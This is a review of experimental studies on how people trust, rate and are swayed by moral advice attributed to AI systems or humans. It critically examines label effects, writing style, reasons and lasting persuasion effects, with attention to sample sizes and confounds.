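Myers and Everett also found that participants trusted an adviser less for recommending that someone be killed as a means of saving others, but more for recommending the sacrifice when the death was a side effect. Much of this pattern reflects participants' own opinions. Before seeing any advice, 70% favoured the sacrifice in the side-effect dilemmas, compared with 42% when the death was a means. After Myers and Everett adjusted for whether participants agreed with the advice, participants trusted an adviser less for recommending the sacrifice in both kinds of dilemma.

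This penalty applied to human advisers as well as AIs. In the second study, after the researchers adjusted for agreement, it was somewhat larger for human advisers who recommended killing. So people distrust AI advisers and utilitarian advisers, but there is little sign that they especially distrust an adviser who is both.

One reason may be that people already expect an AI to be utilitarian. Participants in the second study were more surprised when an AI gave non-utilitarian advice. In a later study, 377 people read about four unlabelled advisers, each of whom judged three versions of a dilemma about killing one employee to save the others. One adviser always recommended killing, one never did, and two varied their advice between versions. When asked which adviser was most likely to be an AI, 48.5% of participants picked the one that always recommended killing, compared with the 25% expected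 by chance.

An earlier version of this study had no consistently utilitarian adviser. In that version, participants thought the adviser most likely to be an AI was the one that changed its mind over an irrelevant detail, such as whether the killer used a hand or a pillow. People may therefore expect an AI to be erratic as well as utilitarian, and their choice depends on which advisers they are offered.

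Garcia and colleagues' raters tended to attribute answers they disagreed with to an AI, which may be partly because people expect an AI to be utilitarian. That expectation is only partly accurate. Davinci-003 approved of fewer personal harms than people did, but Himmelreich found that OpenAI's later reasoning models tended to be more utilitarian on the footbridge dilemma.

#### Agreement with the adviser

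Whether participants agreed with the advice predicted their trust much more strongly than whether the adviser was human or AI. Agreement predicted trust in both kinds of adviser, and its effect did not differ significantly between them. But participants who agreed with an AI were less confident that they would agree with it again than those who agreed with a human. Myers and Everett suggest that people see good advice from an AI as more of a fluke.

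Liu and Moore (2025), in *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions*, studied the role of prior beliefs in a more political setting. Across three experiments, 804 participants read about an AI that looked for unusual patterns in decisions by banks and courts. In one scenario, it found that a loan manager had rejected unusually many mortgage requests from same-sex couples. In another, it found that a judge had sided unusually often with people suing companies over pollution. Liberals would be more likely to welcome an investigation of the loan manager, and conservatives an investigation of the judge.

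Participants were more willing to act on the AI's findings when these suited their politics. This happened in all three experiments, whatever their general attitude to AI. The results for trust were less consistent:

- In the first experiment, with 201 people, politics had no clear effect on trust.
- In the second, with 301 people, it did. For each standard deviation more conservative a participant was, trust in the conservative-leaning findings rose by 0.20 standard deviations relative to the liberal-leaning ones.
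- In the third, with 302 people, Liu and Moore measured attitudes to the specific issues. These affected trust in the scenarios about gay rights, though only just, and had no clear effect in those about the environment.

In the third experiment, a positive attitude to AI in general predicted trust more strongly than did the match between the findings and a participant's beliefs.

Liu and Moore did not include a human investigator for comparison, so they can't tell whether participants would have been just as partisan about a human auditor's report. The AI was a simple pattern detector that gave no moral arguments. Liu and Moore chose it to keep out people's assumptions about more humanlike systems, but their results may not apply to a chatbot that explains its reasons.

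### Whether the label matters more in some scenarios

Garcia and colleagues expect bias against AI to be stronger in moral matters. To test this with labels, researchers have to vary both the label and the kind of scenario, and few have done so.

| Study | Labels | Kinds of scenario compared | What people judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meincke and colleagues | True labels or none | None (20 newspaper dilemmas) | Usefulness |
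| Osborne and Bailey | ChatGPT or online worker | None (one dating problem) | Quality, effectiveness, authenticity |
| Myers and Everett, first study | Human or AI | Killing as a means or as a side effect | Trust, willingness, blame |
| Myers and Everett, second study | Human or AI | Killing to save others or helping strangers over people close by | Trust, willingness, blame |
| Liu and Moore | AI only | Liberal-leaning or conservative-leaning | Trust, fairness, willingness to act |

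Myers and Everett's first study comes closest to Greene's division, because its means dilemmas are similar to his personal ones and its side-effect dilemmas are similar to his impersonal ones. The AI label lowered trust more in the side-effect dilemmas (*p* = .010 for the difference between the two kinds). After adjustment for agreement, the label lowered trust by about 0.5 standard deviations in the side-effect dilemmas and 0.2 in the means dilemmas. One would expect the opposite if direct, personal harm made people especially wary of an AI.

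The difference may not be reliable, though. It did not appear for willingness or blame, and the study used only two dilemmas of each kind, so one unusual dilemma could have produced it. In the second study, the label had about the same effect whether the adviser was judging a killing or a more ordinary choice, such as whether to volunteer for a housing charity or keep a lonely mother company.

When Meincke and colleagues compared their 20 dilemmas, they found four in which participants who had seen the AI's advice chose the AI less often than those who had seen no advice. These four seemed less emotional, and one was about moving other people's unattended beach gear. The human expert had also given clear instructions in these cases, while GPT-4's advice was more abstract, so participants may have been reacting to vague advice rather than to the subject.

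Meincke and colleagues compared the labelled and unlabelled conditions for each dilemma, and no dilemma stood out. But each dilemma had only about 53 choices in each condition, so the margin of error for the difference was roughly 19 percentage points. The label could have mattered much more in some dilemmas than in others without the researchers noticing.

Labels also affect people's responses when there is no moral question. In *Human or machine?* (2026), people gave translations an average of 12.35 points out of 15 when they were labeled as AI and 13.67 when they were labeled as human (*d* = 0.65). In the experiment on health conspiracy theories, participants' confidence in the theory fell 5.9 percentage points more under the human label than under the AI label (*d* = 0.30). *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (2026) describes an earlier experiment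 in which AI-written messages of empathy seemed more empathetic to people who thought a human had written them.

These effects are about as large as those for moral advice, so the label doesn't obviously matter more when the advice is moral. But the comparison is rough, because the researchers asked about different things, used texts of different quality and compared the AI with different humans, from an online worker to a published philosopher. Any of these could hide a real difference between moral and non-moral questions.

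### The missing experiment

None of these studies tests both human and AI labels on all three of personal dilemmas, impersonal dilemmas and non-moral scenarios. Garcia and colleagues' texts would be a good starting point because they cover all three. Researchers could show each text to many people and randomly assign each person to be told that a human wrote it, that an AI wrote it, or nothing about who wrote it. Including texts by both people and models would separate the effect of the label from the effect of the actual author.

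Participants would give their own verdict first, since people trust advice that matches their view whatever its label. They would then say whether they agree with the text's verdict and with its justification. None of the label experiments described here asked both questions, so none measures exactly what Garcia and colleagues' agreement score does. At the end, the researchers would ask participants who they thought had really written the texts, but would keep those who doubted the labels in the main analysis.

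The experiment would have to be large. Researchers need about 200 ratings from separate people to have an 80% chance of detecting a label effect of 0.4 standard deviations in one kind of scenario. They need about 3,100, or 16 times as many, to have the same chance of detecting that the effect is 0.4 in personal dilemmas but only 0.2 in impersonal ones, because that difference is half as large and has to be estimated from four averages instead of two. Letting each person rate several texts would reduce the number of people, but researchers would still need many scenarios of each kind, preferably including matched pairs like Horne and Powell's.

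The results could help decide between two explanations for the label effect. If the effect comes from the ingroup bias that Garcia and colleagues propose, the AI label should lower agreement most in the moral dilemmas. If raters use the label as a clue to who is likely to know best, its effect should depend on the subject even among non-moral scenarios. The AI label might then make no difference, or even raise agreement, when the question is whether to wait before buying a computer.

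## How wording, style and tone affect the ratings

Even without a label, raters can find clues to the author in a text's wording. Garcia and colleagues found that length, typos and the use of "I" strongly predicted whether raters thought a person had written a text, but rarely predicted whether they agreed with it. Other researchers argue that polished language explains why people rate models' moral answers so highly. The evidence for this is only suggestive, because texts that differed in style nearly always differed in content too.

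### Length, typos and first-person pronouns

Garcia and colleagues expected people to write shorter justifications than the models, make more typing errors and use the first person more often. The original texts differed in all three ways. To test whether raters used these clues, the researchers split the texts by each feature and compared how often raters answered "human". The table gives the size of each difference as Cohen's d.

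| Feature that went with "human" guesses | davinci-002 set | davinci-003 set | Rewritten davinci-002 set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter text | 1.25 | 1.80 | 0.01 (not significant) |
| Typos | 0.58 | 1.41 | 0.41 |
| First-person pronouns | 1.04 | 1.68 | 1.09 |

In the rewritten set, raters still took typos as a sign of a human writer, although typos were now about equally common in human and model texts. The researchers had not tried to change the model's use of the first person, which remained a strong clue to who had written a text.

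The original sets can't show which feature raters noticed, because the human texts were shorter and had more typos and more uses of "I". A rater who looked only for "I" would also have called short texts human more often. The rewritten set is better evidence that pronouns mattered, because in that set pronouns predicted raters' guesses and length did not.

However, none of the three features predicted agreement in the original sets, and only first-person pronouns did in the rewritten one. That was the only significant result in nine tests, so it could be due to chance. The article's abstract lists length, typos and pronouns among the cues that influenced both detection and agreement, but the results support this only for pronouns in the rewritten set.

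Garcia and colleagues conclude that these features affect agreement indirectly, by changing the rater's guess about the author. They don't report a test of this indirect effect as a whole, and it would be hard to detect. Suppose raters call 65% of short texts human and 35% of long ones, and believing that a person wrote a text raises agreement by 10 percentage points. Agreement would then be 0.3 × 10, or three points, higher for short texts than for long ones. With 76 raters judging 45 texts each, the margin of error is also about three points, so the study could easily miss an effect of this size.

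The models lost their advantage after the rewriting, which the researchers also took as a sign that linguistic quality matters. This fits the results for length and typos only if "quality" means something other than those two features, such as clarity or organisation, which the researchers did not measure.

### How the word analysis worked

Garcia and colleagues then looked for individual words that predicted raters' answers. They removed common words such as "the" and any word that appeared in fewer than three texts, then kept at most 1,000 of the rest. They scored how prominent each word was in each text, giving more weight to words that few other texts contained.

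They used these lists to train a random forest, a program that combines the predictions of many decision trees, in this case 100, each trained on a different random sample of texts. A decision tree reaches its prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether "appropriate" is prominent in the text and then whether "additionally" is. The forest predicted whether a model wrote the text, whether the rater thought a model wrote it, and whether the rater endorsed the justification.

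A forest of 100 trees is hard to interpret directly, so the researchers used SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), a method that divides each prediction among the words that contributed to it. In an invented example, the forest estimates a 50% chance that a model wrote a text before taking the words "appropriate" and "additionally" into account. The estimate rises to 65% with "appropriate" alone, 60% with "additionally" alone, and 80% with both.

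The contribution of "appropriate" depends on whether it is added before or after "additionally". It adds 15 points if it is added first (65 − 50) and 20 if it is added second (80 − 60), so its SHAP value is the average, 17.5. "Additionally" adds 10 or 15 points, which average 12.5. The two SHAP values add up to the full 30-point rise.

| Words | What they predicted | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
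| "appropriate" | A model wrote the text, and raters thought so | The models often repeated the question, "Is it appropriate to...?" |
| "additionally", "reason" | A model wrote the text, and raters thought so | The models set out their reasoning formally |
| "save", "sacrificing", "choice", "killing" (rewritten set) | A model wrote the text, and raters thought so | These words survived the change of style |
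| "lives", "save", "deaths" | Raters disagreed | They are common in answers to personal dilemmas |
| "murder" | Raters agreed | It is common in statements that killing innocent people is wrong |

SHAP ranks words by how much they influenced the forest's predictions, so a word can rank high even if the forest is often wrong. Garcia and colleagues report that the forest performed about as well as DistilBERT, a small language model they trained on the same texts, but their 2026 article gives no accuracy figure for either.

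An accuracy figure would also need a point of comparison. If raters agreed with 60% of the texts, a program that ignored the words and always predicted agreement would be right 60% of the time. The forest had no information about the raters' own moral views, which presumably affect agreement strongly.

### Why "lives" went with disagreement

Garcia and colleagues suggest that raters tended to reject cost-benefit calculations, possibly because they expected an AI to favour such calculations. But words like "lives", "save" and "deaths" could predict disagreement without causing it, because they often appear in answers to personal dilemmas, where both the human writers and the models approved of the proposed act least often.

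Suppose raters agree with 50% of 100 answers to personal dilemmas and 75% of 100 answers to practical questions. The word "lives" appears in 60 of the answers to dilemmas and in none of the others, and it has no effect on anyone's opinion. Raters will then agree with 50% of the answers that contain the word and 68% of those that don't. A program would find that "lives" predicts disagreement, although the gap comes entirely from the kind of scenario.

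Even within a single dilemma, the verdict could link certain words to higher or lower agreement. A writer who recommends pushing the man off the footbridge will probably mention the five lives this saves, while one who opposes it may call it murder. If most raters oppose pushing him, "lives" will correlate with disagreement and "murder" with agreement, even if raters pay no attention to either word.

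The method also loses how writers use the words. Standard lists of common words to remove include "not", so if the researchers used one, the forest could not distinguish "it is appropriate" from "it is not appropriate". These lists usually include "I" as well, which would explain why first-person pronouns needed a separate test. A sentence such as "saving five lives doesn't justify murder" has words from both the disagreement list and the agreement list.

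Garcia and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They distinguish between cost-benefit vocabulary as a clue that an AI wrote the text and as a sign of utilitarian reasoning, because the models used such vocabulary but did not approve of more sacrifices than people did.

Comparing only texts that give the same verdict on the same dilemma would help here too. If raters agreed with the texts that count lives as often as with the others, the word analysis would be weak evidence of how people respond to that kind of argument.

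### The dispute over GPT-4's style

Raters in Aharoni and colleagues' experiment preferred GPT-4's moral explanations even though the researchers had corrected the grammar and limited the length. Warren, Nichols and colleagues argue in *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* that GPT-4's style explains this preference. Their abstract summarises the original experiment but gives no method or figures for a new test. Aharoni and his co-author Eddy Nahmias published a reply in the same journal in 2025.

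In *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, Liew, Tan and colleagues (2026) cite Warren and colleagues' article as evidence that specialised language and advanced psycholinguistic features can lead people to see an AI as morally superior.

The original ratings give this argument some support. GPT-4's lead was largest for intelligence and rationality, qualities that formal language might suggest, and it had no lead for compassion. Raters who preferred GPT-4 on one quality also tended to prefer it on others. Aharoni and colleagues report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.82 for the ten qualities. This statistic measures how consistently scores rise and fall together, and a value of 0.82 implies an average correlation of about 0.3 between pairs of qualities. The pattern could arise because raters had a good general impression of GPT-4's style or because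 its reasons were better.

Aharoni and colleagues chose not to match the lengths exactly, because a strict word count might have made GPT-4's answers unlike those that users normally see. They also point out that style and content are hard to separate, since people use word choice to infer what a text means. In the armed robbery pair, for example, GPT-4's "autonomy" is a formal word, but it also names a wrong that the student didn't mention. Removing it to make the texts equally plain would also remove one of GPT-4's reasons.

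Aharoni and colleagues recommend matching the lengths of the written answers more closely. They also suggest replacing the answers with something non-verbal, such as illustrations, though it is unclear how a picture would convey a reason like the right to autonomy.

Style may also partly explain why GPT-4o was rated higher than the ethicist Appiah. The Decoder reports that GPT-4o used more moral and positive language. But the two may have given different advice as well, so comparing one model with one columnist can't show that the positive language made the difference.

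Reasons may matter less than one might expect. In a preregistered experiment in *Justification optional*, 1,269 people received moral advice with or without reasons. They accepted the reasoned advice no more readily, whether they thought it came from a chatbot or a human adviser. This doesn't show that style matters instead, because people may have looked mainly at the verdict, and accepting advice is different from thinking it well argued.

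### Intelligence, likeability and moral competence

If a polished style makes a chatbot seem intelligent, people may also assume that it is good at moral questions. Liew and colleagues looked for this link in a survey of 758 people, most of them university students in Malaysia. Participants read dilemmas about topics such as abortion, consent, and conflicts between religion and personal choices. They imagined asking a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude for advice, then rated chatbots on several qualities.

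Two of the ratings measured what the researchers call moral agency. Perceived agency is the belief that a chatbot can act independently and with intentions, and perceived morality is the belief that it can tell right from wrong. The table shows how strongly each rating predicted these beliefs when the researchers held the other ratings constant. For example, people who rated chatbots one standard deviation more intelligent rated their morality 0.20 standard deviations higher.

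| Rating | Link with perceived morality | Link with perceived agency |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | 0.28 | – |
| Likeability | 0.21 | 0.00 (not significant) |
| Intelligence | 0.20 | 0.04 (not significant) |
| Lifelike quality | 0.05 (not significant) | 0.33 |
| Human likeness | 0.01 (not significant) | 0.15 |

People who found chatbots likeable or intelligent thought them better at moral questions, but not more independent. Seeming lifelike or humanlike was linked to perceived morality only through agency. For seeming lifelike, this indirect link was 0.33 × 0.28, or about 0.09. All these links were small, and the ratings together explained 31% of the variation in perceived morality.

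Liew and colleagues suggest that likeability may have a halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality raises people's opinion of others. This worries them because a chatbot can become likeable by flattering its users. But the survey measured everything at once, so a good opinion of the other qualities could instead have made the chatbot seem more likeable, or people who are enthusiastic about AI may have given high ratings throughout.

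The survey also provides little evidence about style itself, because participants rated chatbots in general and did not read any advice. Two of the original questions were about style. They asked whether chatbots communicate in a humanlike manner and whether they communicate "smoothly and elegantly". The researchers dropped both because the answers didn't fit well with answers to the other questions about human likeness.

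Experiments give better evidence for the link between intelligence and morality. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* reports nine preregistered studies with 3,895 participants. In one comparison, participants expected an AI to be more moral when the researchers described it as more intelligent, though they still did not expect it to be more moral than people. The researchers changed the AI's description rather than its writing style, so it remains to be shown that formal wording alone would have the same effect.

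### Warmth, competence and what is at stake

A chatbot's manner may also suit some moral questions better than others. *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment by Lianshan Zhang and Mei Yin Zhao with 447 people in China. Participants first talked to a chatbot about stress for about six minutes. Some got a warm version that used emojis and expressed care, and others got a competent version that was formal, logical and focused on the task.

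Participants then read a dilemma. In the low-severity version, someone would suffer harm that wasn't life-threatening, while in the high-severity version, a life was at risk. The chatbot gave a prepared answer, either accepting harm to prevent greater harm or refusing to cause any harm. Participants rated its trustworthiness, its moral agency and its "moral emotion", meaning its apparent capacity for sympathy and concern.

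Style alone made little difference to perceived moral agency or emotion. Its effect depended on the stakes:

- In low-severity dilemmas, participants tended to see the warm chatbot as more capable of moral emotion and more trustworthy.
- In high-severity dilemmas, they attributed more moral agency and emotion to the competent chatbot, particularly when it gave the utilitarian answer.

The experiment had eight combinations of style, severity and answer, with about 56 people in each. A comparison between two groups of that size can reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more, so the result for competent, utilitarian answers in severe dilemmas needs to be replicated with more people. Dolan gives no effect sizes. Participants formed their impression of the chatbot's manner in an earlier conversation on another subject, so the experiment tests the effect of their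 opinion of the chatbot more than the effect of how its moral advice was worded.

Participants attributed slightly more moral emotion to the chatbot when it accepted a sacrifice. Zhang suggests that they may have seen this as concern for saving lives. *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas* similarly reports that people attributed more moral agency to an AI that made the utilitarian choice (an average of 3.30 against 2.80), with a larger difference for human drivers (4.34 against 2.68). Myers and Everett found that people trusted an adviser less when it recommended killing someone as a means of saving others, so people may attribute more of a moral mind to an adviser and still trust it less.

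Greene's personal dilemmas all involve serious bodily harm, while the impersonal ones range in severity from the runaway trolley to the lost wallet. A comparison of the two categories is therefore partly a comparison of severity.

People may want careful, formal reasoning when lives are at stake but find it pedantic when the question is which bus to take. If so, the same style would raise a model's ratings in some scenarios and lower them in others. This could help explain why Garcia and colleagues' raters agreed more with model texts on personal dilemmas and with human texts on practical questions. Zhang and Zhao's results fit this idea, but they measured trust and impressions of the chatbot, not agreement with its answers.

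The tests of length, typos and pronouns could miss effects that differ between kinds of scenario. Suppose longer text raises agreement by five points in personal dilemmas and lowers it by five in non-moral scenarios. An analysis that combines equal numbers of both would find no effect of length. Garcia and colleagues could check for this by repeating the tests for each kind of scenario.

### How to separate style from reasons

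The most direct method is to give each set of reasons to readers in two styles. Researchers would rewrite a person's argument in a model's polished style and a model's argument in a person's plainer style, and keep the originals for comparison. These invented agreement scores show what they could learn:

| | Plain style | Polished style |
|---|---|---|
| Person's reasons | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Model's reasons | 0.52 | 0.60 |

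An ordinary comparison includes only the person's plain text and the model's polished text, and the model's text scores 10 points higher. In the full table, eight of those points come from the style and two from the reasons. In their rewriting experiment, Garcia and colleagues put a model's reasons into a plainer style but did not put people's reasons into a polished one.

The researchers would also have to vary the verdict, for example by asking people and a model to argue both for and against the proposed act in every dilemma. Neither source could then gain an advantage by giving the more popular answer. Raters would state their own verdict before reading the arguments, so the results could show whether good writing makes people more receptive to a conclusion they reject or only more pleased with one they already accept.

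Combining two sources of reasons, two styles and two verdicts would give eight texts per dilemma, or 240 texts for thirty dilemmas, ten from each of Greene's categories. If 400 people each read one randomly chosen text per dilemma, each text would get about 50 ratings, compared with one in Garcia and colleagues' study. Including both mild and severe cases among the impersonal dilemmas would help separate severity from the directness of the harm.

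The hardest part would be changing the style without changing the reasons. Before the experiment, independent readers could list the reasons in each pair of texts without knowing which was the original, and the researchers could discard any pair whose lists differed. Some texts should also contain weak reasons, such as an irrelevant fact in place of a relevant one. If raters agreed with polished texts just as often when the reasons were weak, that would be much stronger evidence that they were responding to the style.

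## Whether people change their judgments after a model's advice

People can rate advice highly without following it, or be persuaded by advice from a source they distrust. Researchers can measure influence directly by asking people for a moral judgment before and after they read a model's advice, or by giving different advice to different groups. In most of these experiments, people's opinion of an adviser poorly predicted how much their own judgments changed.

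### Everyday dilemmas

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports three online studies in the United Kingdom about conflicts between self-interest and concern for others. In one dilemma, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that it would sell for $300 online.

In the first study, 189 people read six dilemmas, each with four sentences of advice. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a man with a PhD in philosophy. Each participant saw either only altruistic advice or only selfish advice, and then marked on a 100-point slider what the person in the dilemma should do.

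Answers were about 13 points more selfish after selfish advice than after altruistic advice. This gap did not differ significantly between advice attributed to a philosopher and advice attributed to ChatGPT, even though participants rated the supposed philosopher as more reliable (57.6 out of 100, against 51.1 for ChatGPT) and, when the advice was altruistic, as more trustworthy. Myers and Everett also found lower trust in AI advisers.

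Landes and colleagues conclude that the two sources were equally persuasive, but this study alone cannot show this. The effect of the advice differed by about 2 points between the labels, with a margin of error of about 11 points, so one source could have been much more persuasive than the other without the study detecting it.

The second study tested whether a chatbot's past performance affects its influence. First, 490 people answered one of two dilemmas. They then tried out "AdviceAI", which was described as an experimental chatbot but was really GPT-4o. They asked it two questions of their own and read its advice on another dilemma. The researchers had instructed it to give useful answers to one group and useless answers to the other. For example, when one participant in the second group asked how to handle teammates who weren't doing their share, the chatbot suggested daily interpretive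 dance and at least three kinds of potted plant.

Everyone then returned to their first dilemma and read the same sensible advice as in the first study, either altruistic or selfish. The published estimates imply these average changes on the 100-point scale, where a positive number means a more altruistic answer:

| AdviceAI's earlier answers | After altruistic advice | After selfish advice |
|---|---|---|
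| Useful | +6.2 | −17.6 |
| Useless | +11.5 | −17.6 |

Participants noticed the difference in quality. After their first two questions, the two groups' ratings of the chatbot's advice were 3.4 standard deviations apart. Yet the total effect of the final advice was about 24 points for the chatbot with the good record and 29 for the one with the bad record. The margin of error on that difference is about 10 points, so a bad record could have weakened the advice's effect by around five points at most. Participants whose chatbot had the bad record still said they trusted it less and were less willing to follow its advice.

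People also rated selfish advice lower than altruistic advice even when it influenced them more. In the first study, participants gave the selfish advice 39 out of 100 for quality and the altruistic advice 79, a difference of about 1.6 standard deviations. In the second, they again rated the chatbot lower when it gave selfish advice, but that advice changed their answers by an average of 22 points, counting changes in either direction, compared with 15 for altruistic advice. This may be because most people already favoured the altruistic choice, as they did in the third study, so altruistic advice could change their answers less.

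### Good reasons, no reasons and absurd ones

People might have followed the advice because its reasons convinced them, or simply because it came from the chatbot. To separate these possibilities, Landes and colleagues ran a third study with 663 people, in which AdviceAI always gave useful answers to participants' own questions and then recommended the selfish choice.

One group of participants saw the recommendation with the good reasons from the earlier studies. A second group saw it followed by a neutral summary of the dilemma, which was about as long as the reasons but gave none. A third group saw it with absurd reasons, such as the claim that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold for only $200.

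| Advice | Average change in participants' answers |
|---|---|
| Good reasons | About 10 points more selfish |
| No reasons | 7 points more selfish |
| Absurd reasons | 7 points more altruistic |

Advice with absurd reasons was clearly less persuasive than advice with no reasons, by 14 points (Cohen's d of about 0.6). The researchers had not predicted that absurd reasons would push people in the opposite direction, so that result needs repeating.

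The difference between giving good reasons and giving none was about 3 points (d of roughly 0.1), with a margin of error of about 4 points, so it was not statistically significant. Good reasons may have added nothing to the effect of a bare recommendation or doubled it. *Justification optional*, which used a sacrificial dilemma, also found that reasons made no detectable difference. Together, the two results make it unlikely that reasons have a large effect.

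Landes and colleagues infer that people check whether advice "seems good enough" and defer to it if they see nothing obviously wrong. Other explanations are possible. The neutral summary may have made some participants reconsider the extra $100, and participants in this study had just received several useful answers from AdviceAI. A good record might matter more when the advice contains no reasons for people to judge, but the researchers varied the record and the reasons in separate studies.

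Participants who saw advice with reasons rated it much higher on whether it contained good reasons, and they were more likely to say that the reasons had made them rethink their answer. But their answers moved hardly any further than those of participants who saw no reasons. A high rating for a justification is therefore evidence that readers found it acceptable, but it is a poor guide to whether it changed their minds. People's own reports of having reconsidered also seem unreliable.

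If people mostly check that advice is good enough, Garcia and colleagues' yes-or-no question about each justification may capture what influences them better than a finer comparison, such as asking which of two answers seems more rational. Blind raters' preference for GPT-4's explanations could be real and still make little difference to someone who reads only one explanation.

### The switch and the footbridge

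Unlike those dilemmas, the switch and footbridge dilemmas in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* involved serious harm. The participants were 130 people in Japan, 56 of them students and 74 aged 65 or over. After they judged each dilemma, an experimenter reminded them of their answer and showed them a video of ChatGPT writing an argument against it. The participants then read the argument aloud and judged the dilemma again.

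In the switch dilemma, 42 people (32%) reversed their verdict, and 48 (37%) did in the footbridge dilemma. The researchers had expected fewer reversals on the footbridge, because strong feelings about pushing someone to his death should be hard to change by argument. Only 35 people had approved of pushing the man at the start, so at least 13 of the 48 must have moved from rejecting the push to approving of it.

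The difference between the dilemmas was not significant, but its margin of error was about 10 percentage points, so the experiment would have missed a moderate difference in either direction. Participants found the arguments about equally persuasive for both dilemmas, with average ratings of 3.53 and 3.35 out of 5.

General trust in AI did not predict who reversed their verdict. People who had found a dilemma difficult were more likely to reverse their verdict in both dilemmas, and people who had felt less confident were more likely to in the switch dilemma. In the footbridge dilemma, older adults who reversed their verdict scored lower on most of the cognitive tests. This suggests that the arguments were most persuasive to people who were unsure, regardless of how much they trusted AI.

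It is less clear how much of the effect was due to the arguments, because no group answered twice without them and none received the same arguments from a person. Reading a rebuttal of their own view aloud in front of an experimenter may also have pressured people to change their judgments.

### Cadets with a human or robot adviser

In online studies, people usually meet an adviser for a few minutes. *Robots in the moral loop* reports an experiment in which 62 US military cadets, with an average age of 19, worked with an adviser for three months as part of a course. The researchers randomly assigned 21 of them to a human adviser and 41 to a humanoid robot. Both kinds of adviser helped with tasks such as gathering intelligence and checking targets in a simulated command centre.

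At the end, the cadets faced an imaginary war and chose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians. Sacrificing every soldier to save the civilians would kill about six million people, and sacrificing every civilian to save the soldiers would kill about four million. The cadets first chose without advice. They then received a written recommendation from their adviser to minimise total deaths and chose again. Finally, they received a recommendation to minimise civilian deaths instead and chose a third time.

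| | Human adviser | Robot adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their choice after the first recommendation | 10 of 21 (48%) | 20 of 41 (49%) |
| Of those, changed again after the second | 10 of 10 | 18 of 20 |

Cadets with the robot changed their judgments about as often as those with a human adviser, even though some of them expressed distrust. Landes and colleagues found the same split between trust and influence online. With so few cadets, though, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is about 26 percentage points. The result rules out the idea that cadets follow only human advisers, but one adviser could still be much more influential than the other.

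The cadets' changes of mind were also easy to undo. Of the 30 who changed their judgment after the first recommendation, 16 ended up exactly where they had started. About a third of all the cadets finished more protective of civilians than they began, and only one finished less protective. The second recommendation may have been easier to accept because it suited the cadets' original leanings and always came last.

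The setting was more realistic than an online survey, but the measurement was still a questionnaire about a hypothetical war. No group answered three times without advice, so some cadets may have changed their choice because someone asked again. The experiment also cannot show what three months of working together added, since no one received the advice from a stranger. One cadet with a human adviser could not remember who the adviser was. The researchers had prepared the recommendations as fixed texts, so the experiment tests whether people listen to a robot, and only indirectly how well a language model argues.

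### Whether the changes last

The cadets changed their judgments back within minutes, but only after their adviser had argued for the other side. Two experiments from April 2026 tested how talking to a chatbot affects people over the following two weeks.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 53 people recruited through the University of Hong Kong. Each participant rated eight acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After each rating, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the same act again. In four rounds, the chatbot tried to change the rating. In the other four, the control condition, it chatted about something neutral, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Forty-seven of the participants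 rated the acts once more 14 to 16 days later.

The chatbot, which ran on a model from the Chinese company ByteDance, argued that the act was less wrong if the first rating was above 5 and more wrong if it was below 5. If the rating was exactly 5, the direction was random.

| Condition | First rating | After the chat | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
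| Chatbot argued for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral chat (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Ratings rose by about one and a quarter points in one direction and fell by half a point in the other, and both changes were still there two weeks later. Participants' views on how much punishment the person deserved changed much less consistently.

Because of how the chatbot chose which direction to argue, regression to the mean can make it look persuasive. Suppose a person's rating of an act varies between 5 and 7 from day to day. If she gives it a 7 on the first day, her next rating will probably be lower, even if nobody argues with her. Low ratings likewise tend to rise. The average in the neutral condition hides this tendency because it combines high ratings that fall with low ratings that rise.

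Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses ruled out regression to the mean. The most convincing check would be to split the neutral rounds by first rating in the same way. Regression is an unlikely explanation for a change within five minutes, when people remember their first answer, but it becomes more plausible after two weeks. In the abstract, Teng and colleagues describe the effect as growing over those two weeks, but the ratings after the chat and at the follow-up did not differ significantly.

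The neutral condition also involved no discussion of the act. Some people may have moderated their ratings because they spent five minutes thinking about it, whatever the chatbot argued. To separate this effect from that of the chatbot's arguments, the researchers would need a chatbot that discusses the act without taking a side.

Participants rated the persuasive and neutral chatbots as about equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that people did not notice the attempt to influence them. But they did not ask participants whether the chatbot had tried to change their minds, and ratings of how convincing a chatbot was are hard to compare between a conversation about cats and one about nepotism. Still, the ratings again show that a chatbot can shift people's judgments without seeming especially convincing to them.

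In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of regression by randomly assigning the direction of the chatbot's argument. They set up one version of GPT-4o to argue from moral rules and another to argue from outcomes. In their first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone, discussed each with one of the two chatbots a week later, and judged them alone again two weeks after that.

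In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act leads to a better overall outcome, and in the other ten it does not. Comparing the two sets gives each person two scores:

- utilitarian score *U* = share of pointless harms rejected − share of beneficial harms rejected
- deontological score *D* = share of beneficial harms rejected ÷ (1 − *U*)

Someone who rejects nine of the ten pointless harms and six of the ten beneficial ones has a *U* of 0.3 and a *D* of 0.6 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.86. Unlike Garcia and colleagues' approval rates, these scores allow for harms that a utilitarian would refuse too. (If someone rejects all the pointless harms and none of the beneficial ones, *U* is 1 and *D* would require dividing by zero, so the researchers excluded the five people who answered this way.)

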